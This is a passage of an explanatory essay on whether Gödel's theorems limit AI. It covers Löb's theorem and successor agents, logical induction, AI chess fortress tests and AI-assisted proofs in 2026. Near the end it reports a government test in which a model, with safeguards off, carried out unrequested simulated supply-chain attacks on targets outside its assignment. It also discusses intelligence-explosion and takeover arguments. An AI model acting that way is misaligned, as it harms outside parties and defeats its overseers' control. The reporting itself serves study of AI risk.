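*On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that the theorem holds only for arbitrary programs, which an operator doesn't have to accept. A cautious operator could use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the programs it certifies as harmless. Panigrahy and Sharan show that such a checker will still fail to certify some harmless programs. Their example is a program that does harm if the checker certifies it as harmless and otherwise does nothing. An accurate checker won't certify it, so the operator never runs a program that would in fact have done no harm, a loss most operators could accept.

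In practice, a cautious checker might reject nearly every program of interest. Nobody knows how to define harm to people precisely enough for a proof, or how to prove much about what a large neural network will do in the world. These are serious obstacles to guaranteeing safety, but they don't come from the halting problem, and better methods might reduce them. If the theorem did rule out every useful guarantee, that would be a reason to worry about powerful machines, but it wouldn't be evidence that machines will be weak.

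### Trusting a successor

A machine that reasons only by proof has a similar difficulty with other machines like itself. This difficulty follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, which also underlies the contradiction that Chalmers and McCullough found in Penrose's second argument.

**Löb's theorem** applies to any formal system F that contains enough arithmetic. If F proves "if S is provable in F, then S is true" for some statement S, then F also proves S.

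In other words, F can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it can already prove that statement. The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose that F proves "if F proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" to F as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that F does not prove S.
3. A contradiction in the enlarged system would amount to a proof of S in F. So the enlarged system has proved that it is itself consistent.
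4. By the second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, which means that F proves S.

In their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to machines that build other machines. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of very similar agents, which then approve others, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

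An agent might take an action only if it can prove in a formal system F that the action is safe. To approve a successor that uses the same axioms and rule, it can't check every action in advance, because the successor will meet situations the agent hasn't foreseen. It therefore needs a general proof in F that, for each possible action, if F proves the action is safe, then it is safe. But by Löb's theorem, F would then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If F is sound, no such general proof exists in F, so the agent can't approve a successor as strong as itself.

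LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. The agent may be able to approve a successor with weaker axioms if F proves those axioms sound. That successor could then approve only one with still weaker axioms, so the agents would lose reasoning power with each generation.

The obstacle prevents an agent from approving a better machine by this kind of proof, but not from building one. People are in the same position. A professor can't prove that everything a gifted student will ever prove is true, but she can hire the student based on past work. An agent can also check each of its successor's proofs as it appears instead of trusting them all in advance, but this takes time and the agent has to be present.

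*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that choose the action with the best expected result would do so.

To reason this way about mathematics, an agent needs sensible probabilities for statements it has not yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory doesn't provide them, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if the proof would take centuries to find. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a method called logical induction, which treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in each statement is worth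 $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the agent gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent one day, anyone can buy or sell shares in it for 50 cents that day.

The agent is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits from its prices. For example, the agent might price statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7", for digits that it can't calculate yet. If it kept pricing them at 5 cents, a trader could buy them all and profit in the long run, because about a tenth of them appear to be true. The agent therefore has to learn a price near 10 cents, long before it can calculate the digits.

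Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors recognise many patterns before they can prove them, and that they strongly trust their own reasoning. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned that it would later give a statement a probability of 90 per cent, it would already give it about that probability. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the inductor never claims to have proved its conclusions true. It can give the consistency of its own axioms a probability between 0 and 1, as a mathematician might.

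The method is a mathematical ideal, and the known algorithm for it is far too slow to use. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so they don't establish how good the agent's estimates are on a particular day. Still, the method shows that a computable agent can have reasonable confidence in itself and in others like it. *Logical Induction* (2016), a longer paper on the method, presents it as a first step towards a theory of agents that must reason about themselves with limited deductive power.

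Most valuable work doesn't require anyone to guarantee its accuracy. A system that looks for software flaws can be wrong nine times out of ten and still be powerful, because a quick test shows which flaws are real. These theorems limit what people, or the system itself, can guarantee about its behaviour in every possible case, but they don't make the system less capable.

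## How machines perform in mathematics and chess

Penrose supported his view with examples as well as Gödel's theorem. He described tasks in chess and mathematics that he thought people can do because they understand them, and that computers fail at because they only calculate. These examples are easier to assess than claims about an idealised human mind, because anyone can give the same tasks to a program.

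### Gödel's own theorems

Lucas's argument depends on a person following Gödel's reasoning, but computers have also worked through that reasoning several times. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, completed a proof of the first incompleteness theorem with a program called the Boyer–Moore theorem prover. Shankar defined the formal system, worked out how to code its formulas as data, planned the proof and broke it into a long series of smaller results. The program then proved each result from the ones before it.

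In 2013 Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, produced the first machine-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem, using the proof assistant Isabelle. Most textbooks only sketch this proof because it requires showing that the proof of the first theorem can be carried out within the formal system itself. Paulson started from an unusually detailed written proof by the mathematician Stanisław Świerczkowski and divided it into steps small enough for Isabelle to verify.

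Wilfried Sieg and Clinton Field wanted a program that would find the proofs instead of checking them. They described one in 2005 that found proofs of both theorems, but they had given it a good deal to start from:

- The formal system can express basic facts about its own formulas and proofs.
- It can reason about what it proves in a few simple ways.
- It contains a sentence equivalent to the statement that the system does not prove that sentence.

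From there the program used general strategies for logical deduction and some hints about when to switch between reasoning about the system and reasoning inside it. Sieg and Field supplied the self-referring sentence, which is probably the most original idea in Gödel's paper. Their program shows that the remaining steps take little ingenuity, but it doesn't show that a machine could have discovered the theorems.

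Penrose could accept all of this, since he doesn't deny that a computer can check a proof. He claims that people can see that a system is sound, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true. The programs proved only what follows if a system is consistent, but Gödel proved no more than that, so any special ability people have here must be something other than following his proof.

### The chess positions

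In *Shadows of the Mind* Penrose shows a chess position in which Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, but White's pawns form an unbroken wall across the board. Black can't get through, so White can draw by moving the king behind the wall. Most chess players see this quickly. Deep Thought, one of the strongest chess computers of its time, instead captured a rook with a White pawn, which opened the wall and gave Black a winning position. Penrose took this as a sign that the computer did not understand what a wall of pawns is.

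In 2017 the Penrose Institute, which studies consciousness, published another position of this kind. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, but the queen, the rooks and the king are stuck behind pawns on one side of the board. The three bishops all move on dark squares, so White can draw by moving the king only between light squares, where they can never attack it. White could also capture either rook with a pawn, but that would release Black's pieces and lose the game. Fritz, a well-known chess engine, judged that Black had an overwhelming advantage.

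An engine would go wrong here because it looks ahead through many possible sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches, giving heavy weight to extra pieces. In a blocked position, a person notices that nothing can change and stops calculating, but the engine searches through the enormous number of ways Black can shuffle the bishops, none of which changes the score. The rules allow a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but few searches look that far ahead.

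In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) investigated whether any program could overcome this weakness. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and they used its program AlphaZero, which learns chess only by playing against itself. They assembled 53 test positions, including the 2017 position, a second one by Penrose, variations on both, and other positions in which one side can't break through. The program had to estimate the result on a scale where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. An estimate within 0.25 of the right value counted as correct.

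| Program | Search per position | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, short training | 1 million simulations | 3.6% |
| AlphaZero, full training | 100 million simulations | 45.3% |
| Stockfish 8 | 20 minutes | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 20 minutes | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1, which has code for detecting fortresses | 20 minutes | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero, short training that included games from the test positions | 1 million simulations | 96.2% |

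In the last row, the program started half of its practice games from positions in the researchers' two sets of puzzles. They did not give it the solutions, so it had to learn by trial and error that neither side could win. After a further change let it practise positions closer to the fifty-move limit, it got all 53 right.

This training may look like cheating, since a person doesn't need to play thousands of games from a position to see that it is blocked. Zahavy and colleagues therefore also trained the program on 36 of the positions and tested it on the other 17. It got 88 per cent of them right when the training set included variations of the same positions, but only 12 per cent when they had left out the 2017 position and everything similar to it. People seem to be much better at carrying the idea of a blocked position over to one that looks different. (The researchers say that people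 can solve most such puzzles, but they give no measured success rate for human players.)

They also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players, rewarding most of them for playing differently from the rest. Some of the players solved the two Penrose positions without having practised on them. For 54.7 per cent of the whole set, at least one player found the right answer. The researchers conclude that there is "no fundamental or incomputable problem" in these positions. AlphaZero had difficulty because it had learned from games that begin at the normal starting position, where three bishops on the same colour hardly ever occur.

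Gödel's theorem has no bearing on chess, because chess has only finitely many positions and a computer with enough time and memory could work out the correct result of every one. The improvement between two versions of Stockfish, from 32 to 57 per cent, also came from better software running on ordinary processors. Stockfish 15 dates from 2022 and later versions are stronger, so these figures don't measure today's engines. Even in 2023, good engines still got more than 40 per cent of the positions wrong, so the weakness had not disappeared.

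Strong human players sometimes make the same mistake as Deep Thought. One of the test positions comes from a 1970 game between Petrosian and Hazai. Hazai was losing and offered his queen as a trap. Petrosian took it, which let Hazai close the position so that the extra queen was useless. This mistake is not evidence that Petrosian did not understand chess.

### Examination problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems that need little advanced knowledge but much ingenuity. In 2024 two Google DeepMind programs together solved four of them, which would have earned a silver medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, whereas students get nine hours for all six. In 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in English, kept to the students' time limit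 and each solved five, enough for a gold medal. Neither solved the sixth problem, though five students got full marks.

FrontierMath is a harder test, with problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned from mathematicians. Problems in the hardest group, Tier 4, may take a specialist weeks. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in many of the original problems, and a system can't score on a problem whose official answer is wrong. But those errors could not explain most of the rise.

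A program marks FrontierMath by comparing the final answer with the correct one, so a system may get credit for a good guess or for an argument with gaps. The mathematicians who wrote the problems also already knew how to solve them. Open problems don't have these weaknesses, and systems did much worse on them. Epoch AI collected 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the best system solved two within a fixed budget.

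Nobody else had solved those two of the 68 problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had settled a problem somewhat famous among mathematicians.

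### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Engineers use them constantly, but mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or whether its speed can become infinite at some point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

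On 8 September 2026 OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the flow can break down. The institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI says it has proved the two that amount to a disproof of smoothness. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof concerns a fluid at rest that is set in motion by a smooth outside force. A vortex spirals inwards and spins faster and faster as its core shrinks, although the total energy stays finite.

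OpenAI used a model that it had not released. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes how the company ran many copies of the model at once as agents that exchanged messages:

1. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a related problem about fluids without viscosity.
2. Roughly 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.
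3. Another model spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, so that a computer could check it.

If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years. An exhaustive search of the kind Gödel described to von Neumann could not have reached a 166-page proof in that time, so the agents must have ruled out almost all the possibilities without trying them, as people do when they look for a proof.

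It is harder to say how much the system relied on people's work. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, and mathematicians were already close to solving it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had worked on related questions for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's software. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see this work before it was published, but The Pioneer reports that the company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. OpenAI had also tried the model on all six unsolved Millennium problems, including P versus NP, but announced a solution to only one.

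A Lean proof is good evidence that the result is correct. A person only has to check whether the statement Lean verified really is the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the formal proof gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians still believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the proof "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting.

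In October OpenAI published a further 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. (Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706.) Many come with Lean proofs, but someone still has to check that the formal statements match what the manuscripts claim. OpenAI warns that those without Lean proofs may contain errors, and their results count only as claims until other mathematicians have checked them. Refereeing one difficult paper can take a specialist months, so the total is a poor guide to how much new mathematics the release contains.

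On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the flow breaks down without any outside force. This result is less certain than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that the 79-page proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released. The newspaper's *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* adds that as of 22 November nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

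### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge also announced on 20 November that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had for decades been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a function called the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function's zeros determine how much the number of primes below a given size differs from the usual estimate.

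Alpöge did not write a conventional paper. He published a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines, divided into 175,187 files. The people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, spent the next day checking it, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". They had looked for several kinds of error:

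- The formal statement might not be the real hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that it matches the definition that Mathlib already contained.
- The proof might rely on a hidden assumption. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.
- Lean's own checker might have a bug. Separately written checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof as well.
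- The files might contain code that interferes with the checking. The checkers therefore worked on a copy of the proof that contained no runnable code.

On 22 November a few of the checks were still running. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), these included a second pass over the entire proof by Lean's standard checker. The completed checks had found no errors.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. By Gödel's second theorem, a guarantee that covers all of Lean's logic has to assume something beyond that logic. This is hardly a reason to doubt the result, since mathematicians accept the consistency of set theory, which also can't be proved without assuming something beyond set theory.

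Alpöge contributed a good deal to the proof. He chose the approach and directed the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge writes that near the end it "far outpaced me". He says in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them may make no sense. Because the proof was joint work, it doesn't show what Claude would have done without him. It also doesn't show that a computer was necessary. On the same day, according to Understanding AI, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it.

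The Clay Mathematics Institute has not accepted either solution for its prize. The prize's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In December the institute's president, Martin Bridson, pointed out that these rules predate AI, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

The proof came much sooner than most people expected. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Forecasters with good track records had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10 per cent.

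The new proof also settles the example Koellner used to show how hard it can be to judge whether a formal system is consistent. Anyone who accepts the proof now knows that Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom is consistent. They know this from an ordinary proof that a person and a computer found, not from a special kind of insight.

### What these results can refute

The events of 2026 would refute any argument from Gödel's theorem that computers could never do original mathematics or help to settle problems that defeat the best human mathematicians. Even if one discounts every result that still awaits checking, the Riemann proof and the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes remain as counterexamples. The blocked chess positions also count against this kind of argument, although the evidence there consists of a few successes and an explanation of the failures.

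But neither Lucas's argument nor Penrose's requires such predictions. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in nearly every respect. Penrose's thesis is about everything that an idealised human mind could prove, so no finite list of theorems proved by machines can refute it.

These results also don't test the ability that Penrose says machines lack. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, so the hypothesis is not one of the statements that, by Gödel's theorem, a program working from those axioms can't prove. A test of the disputed ability would have to check whether a machine can propose an axiom beyond those people gave it and offer good reasons to believe it. Human mathematicians hardly ever do this either. Most spend their careers proving things from axioms they learned as students.

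Penrose might also say that the understanding in these proofs belongs to the people whose work the models learned from. This objection doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games, but it does apply to the language models, which were trained on a large part of published mathematics. Human mathematicians also learn from other people's work, though, and Claude was able to use what it had learned for something new, since nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for it to copy.

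### A machine that teaches Gödel's theorems

The complaint that people have learned little from the Navier–Stokes proof is about understanding, which proof checkers don't measure. A mathematician who understands a theorem can usually explain it, answer questions about it and say which parts matter. James Maynard of Oxford was excited by the Riemann proof but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and he noted that no human yet fully understands it. The proof's length is part of the reason. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft guide to its methods, so the ideas may become clear with time.

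The philosopher Theodor Nenu proposes to judge machines by their ability to explain, using what another philosopher, Peter Millican, calls the Tutoring Test. The machine has to help people understand a difficult academic subject, whereas in Turing's original test it tries to pass for a person in conversation. Nenu suggests Gödel's theorems as the subject, with logicians among the questioners. He argues that a machine that did well in long conversations with them would genuinely understand the theorems, and that this would show the Lucas–Penrose argument to be flawed, even if nobody could say exactly where.

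The subject is well chosen because Penrose's case depends on what people understand when they follow Gödel's proof. A tutor would have to explain, for instance, why a person who accepts Peano arithmetic should accept its Gödel sentence, and why the same reasoning fails for a system that might be inconsistent. Putnam accused Lucas of missing this distinction.

Penrose does not appear to have replied to Nenu's proposal in print. He can't dismiss the test as irrelevant, because he wrote earlier that a robot's lack of awareness ought to show in a long enough interrogation. He would presumably predict that the tutor would eventually fail, and if it hadn't yet, he could say that the conversation had been too short. He could say this after any real conversation, since all of them are finite, so his answer doesn't help predict how well a machine will teach in practice.

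He could also say, as he did when he discussed a computer that gives correct answers by chance, that what matters is how the machine knows which statements are true. Many textbooks explain Gödel's theorems, and a language model may have learned to repeat those explanations. This objection has some force against an easy version of the test, but an examiner could meet most of it by asking for things that no textbook contains. For example, she could invent a proof with a subtle mistake and ask the tutor to find the mistake, explain it to a student and repair the proof. If the tutor did this reliably with new examples, one could still deny that it was aware of anything, as Searle would, but it would be hard to say what part of the skill was missing.

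In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose imagines a similar conversation, in which the designer of a robot mathematician leads it into a contradiction. Chalmers attributes the contradiction to the robot's certainty that it is consistent. A tutor doesn't need that certainty, and a good one would tell the student that its explanations might contain mistakes and show her how to check them.

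## Whether the claimed limits bear on AI risk

A machine could be bad at teaching Gödel's theorems and still be good at breaking into computers. Claim 4, that the difference between minds and machines shows in tasks that matter, is about abilities like breaking into computers. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about mathematics and the brain, this would be reassuring only if a dangerous machine would need the ability that machines lack.

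### What a dangerous machine would have to do

Most arguments for AI risk assume that machines will become very good at planning, persuasion, attacking software, scientific research or improving AI itself. A consistent machine that reasons only by proof can't prove the Gödel sentence for its own reasoning. This would limit the danger only if one of those activities required proving that sentence.

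- A planner chooses actions that are likely to lead to a goal. It needs good estimates of what people and things will do, and such estimates are hardly ever proofs.
- Persuasion works if the listener changes their mind. The speaker doesn't have to prove anything, and what they say doesn't even have to be true.
- An attacker needs to find one flaw in one program, and can learn whether an attack works by trying it. Rice's theorem is more of a problem for the defender, who would like to know that no flaws remain.
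- Scientists rely on measurements and on fairly weak mathematics. If Feferman is right, a system no more doubtful than Peano arithmetic covers all the mathematics that science uses.
- Engineers improve an AI system by changing how they train it and measuring whether the result does better. A machine could do the same without proving that its successor's reasoning is sound.

Gödel's second theorem does affect one everyday task, as the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of *Shadows of the Mind*. A robot that stores everything it knows as sentences and reasons by logical deduction may have to establish that it doesn't know somebody's telephone number and can't work it out. Inconsistent beliefs imply every statement, including any telephone number, so a proof that the number doesn't follow from the robot's beliefs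 would also show that those beliefs are consistent. Under the theorem, the robot can't prove their consistency from the beliefs themselves. McCarthy's solution is for the robot to prove only that, if its beliefs are consistent, the number doesn't follow from them. That is enough for it to decide to look the number up.

McCarthy found it implausible that what people can think depends much on the finer points of Gödel's theorem, except in the theory of computable functions.

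### The case that machines would stall

A defender of claim 4 doesn't have to argue that Gödel sentences are useful. They could argue that seeing the truth of such sentences is only the clearest sign of a much more general ability:

1. People can understand ideas, and this ability is not computational. Recognising that a Gödel sentence is true is one use of it.
2. Major advances in science depend on the same ability, because they need new concepts as well as deductions from old ones.
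3. Computers can combine and extend the concepts that people have given them, perhaps extremely fast, but sooner or later they will need a new concept and fail to find it.
4. AI research is a science too. Machines that tried to improve themselves would therefore stall once they had used up the ideas that people had supplied.

Penrose accepts something like the first step, since he thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand rather than a talent for logic. If the whole argument were right, machines that run on ordinary computers could not improve themselves to the point of far surpassing people, one of the outcomes that people worried about AI fear most.

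The second step is the weak point, because Gödel's theorem is about statements that a formal system can't prove. It doesn't connect the ability to accept those statements with the ability to invent the transistor or a better way of training neural networks. The same mental faculty might underlie both abilities, but that is a psychological claim that would need its own evidence. A lasting failure of machines on problems that need new ideas but no new axioms would be one kind of evidence. Machines' recent results on open problems in mathematics count against the simplest version of the prediction that they will fail in this way. Defenders of the prediction could still reply that people chose the problems and were already close to solving some of them.

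A stall would also remove only some of the danger. Attackers can do great damage with known kinds of software flaws, and a machine that only recombined existing ideas could search millions of programs for them. People would still have new ideas and give them to machines.

### Good and Chalmers on the intelligence explosion

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Many later arguments for AI risk start from this idea.

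Good did not think that Gödel's theorem showed minds to be superior to machines. In *Human and Machine Logic*, first published in 1967, Good (2003) answers Lucas by treating Gödel's construction as a program, C. Given a program F that lists theorems, C produces a new program that also prints F's Gödel sentence. A person can beat F by writing down that sentence, but Good calls the victory "hollow", because a second computer running C could do the same. Repeating the process leads to naming ever larger ordinals. Good concluded that any argument for the superiority of minds would have to rest on this "transfinite counting" instead of on Gödel's theorem. He titled a further note on the subject, from 1969, "Gödel's Theorem is a Red Herring".

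Good believed that a program written well enough could name ordinals as far as any person could, but he did not prove it. Whether he was right hardly matters for AI risk, because naming large ordinals is even further from planning or hacking than arithmetic is. He also wrote that the only reason he knew to think machines could not do creative intellectual work was the weak one that they had not done it yet.

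Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out Good's reasoning as an argument with three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, barring disasters or decisions to stop. Lucas's and Penrose's arguments bear on the first premise. Chalmers supports that premise mainly by claiming that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour.

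Chalmers thinks Lucas and Penrose are wrong, but he says his argument doesn't depend on this, because the AI doesn't have to be a computer. If Penrose is right about the brain, engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same quantum processes. Chalmers takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical influences behaviour, because it might be impossible to build or emulate. He sees little evidence for it but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

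Chalmers's reply to Penrose shows that human-level AI would remain possible even if Penrose were right, but Penrose's theory would still affect when to expect it. If matching people required a device based on physics that nobody yet understands, faster chips and larger neural networks would not be enough, and the danger might be much further off. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive, so he can ignore such a delay. Someone deciding what to do about AI in the next ten years would have good reason to care whether Penrose's theory was true.

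Chalmers thinks the third premise depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He lists several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit. Returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent in the next generation and 2.5 per cent in the one after. Or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. The argument that machines would stall implies that the thesis fails for computers somewhere near the human level. It may fail there, but Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect that, because it applies equally to a simple theorem-proving program and a vastly more capable one, as long as each is consistent and covers enough arithmetic.

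An intelligence explosion also does not require a machine with every human ability. Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs a capacity, such as programming skill, that helps a system build systems with more of it, and a second capacity that people care about and that tends to grow with the first. His examples of the second include doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world. A machine could get steadily better at programming and designing weapons and still be unable to see some truths that mathematicians can see.

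### Could a computer build something beyond itself?

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, thinks the theory of computation refutes Chalmers. Chalmers describes Bringsjord's main argument in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Mathematicians can define imaginary machines more powerful than any Turing machine, such as one that solves the halting problem. No Turing machine can create such a machine. So if AI starts at the level of Turing machines, it can never produce superintelligence, which Bringsjord places at the higher level. He adds that people are already at that level, in which case AI can't even match them.

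Chalmers replies that intelligence in the ordinary sense does not depend on which class of problems a machine can compute. If people are at the level of Turing machines, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord has given no reason to think that any person is close to the upper limit of that level. There would be plenty of room at the same level for machines more intelligent than Einstein. Chalmers also thinks the theorem about creation covers only a machine that works with its own resources and has digital inputs and outputs. If uncomputable processes exist in nature, an ordinary computer could observe them and send out instructions for building a device that uses them.

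Bringsjord has argued elsewhere from Gödel's theorem that people are already at the higher level, but Chalmers thinks such arguments fail. If people were at that level, Chalmers's answer to Penrose would apply here too.

No theorem prevents a program from writing a better program. A short program can print every possible text, starting with the shortest, so it will eventually print the code of every program anyone could write, including the most capable ones. This method is impractical because it would take far too long and the good programs would be lost among the useless ones. The difficulty is in finding and recognising the better program, which takes clever search and good tests.

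A more modest version of the argument is that nobody can be certain AI will ever match people. It is logically possible that people can compute more than Turing machines can, and that neither AI nor the process of building it ever goes beyond Turing machines. The argument is correct, but a danger doesn't have to be certain to deserve attention. Chalmers remarks that even a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

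Popular writers state the conclusion more boldly. Mind Matters (2019), a website that argues against the idea that minds are computers, claims that AI can't write ever more powerful software because that would take creativity and "creativity is noncomputable". In support, it cites Bringsjord's Lovelace Test, which it describes as requiring a machine to do something that its programmer can't explain. But engineers often can't explain why a large neural network gives a particular answer, although every step of the calculation is ordinary arithmetic. So a programmer's inability to explain something doesn't show that it is noncomputable. The site also reports the view of a guest, Winston Ewert, that AI cannot create an intelligence greater than itself. Any general rule of this kind is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero, which began by playing chess at random and became far better at it than its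 programmers.

Bringsjord has a better objection that doesn't depend on computability. In a Mind Matters (2022) interview, he says that predictions based on faster computers reflect "some kind of hardware fetish", because the hard part is finding out which processes to run. Chalmers had made nearly the same point in 2010, when he called software the biggest bottleneck and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. This is a reasonable ground for doubting a forecast, but unlike a mathematical limit, it can weaken or strengthen from year to year with progress in software.

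In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only that it is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, and don't rule out other kinds of theory. A machine also wouldn't need to be a perfect model of a person to be dangerous.

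### What AI systems have done so far

In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web described the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, by tampering with software those targets relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs. The whole attack was simulated, so these figures don't show how often it would succeed against a defended company.

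OpenAI's own assessment supports the same conclusion. In early September, it announced that Astra was its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI both set that threshold and judged that Astra had crossed it.

The evidence about AI research is weaker because it comes from a company assessing its own product. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Both findings can be true because a model can take over a large share of the work without making the whole process much faster, for example if people still have to check the results or wait for experiments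 to finish.

These results can't show whether there is a higher level of ability that computers will never reach. They are evidence against the idea that a program needs uncomputable insight to carry out a complicated attack or do a substantial part of AI research. If progress stopped at the current level, existing systems could still do harm.

### Danger without experience

Penrose now talks more about what machines lack than about what they can't do. In interviews with the video channel mk_thisisit, summarised by TubeGraph, he objects to the name "artificial intelligence" because "intelligence requires consciousness", and proposes "artificial cleverness" instead. He compares current AI to mathematics students who can cleverly repeat what they have learned without necessarily understanding it. But he accepts that these systems perform tasks powerfully, and says that computers have become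 so powerful that people lose sight of what they are doing. He still believes that consciousness goes beyond computable physics, and explained why again in a 2024 talk, posted online as FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*

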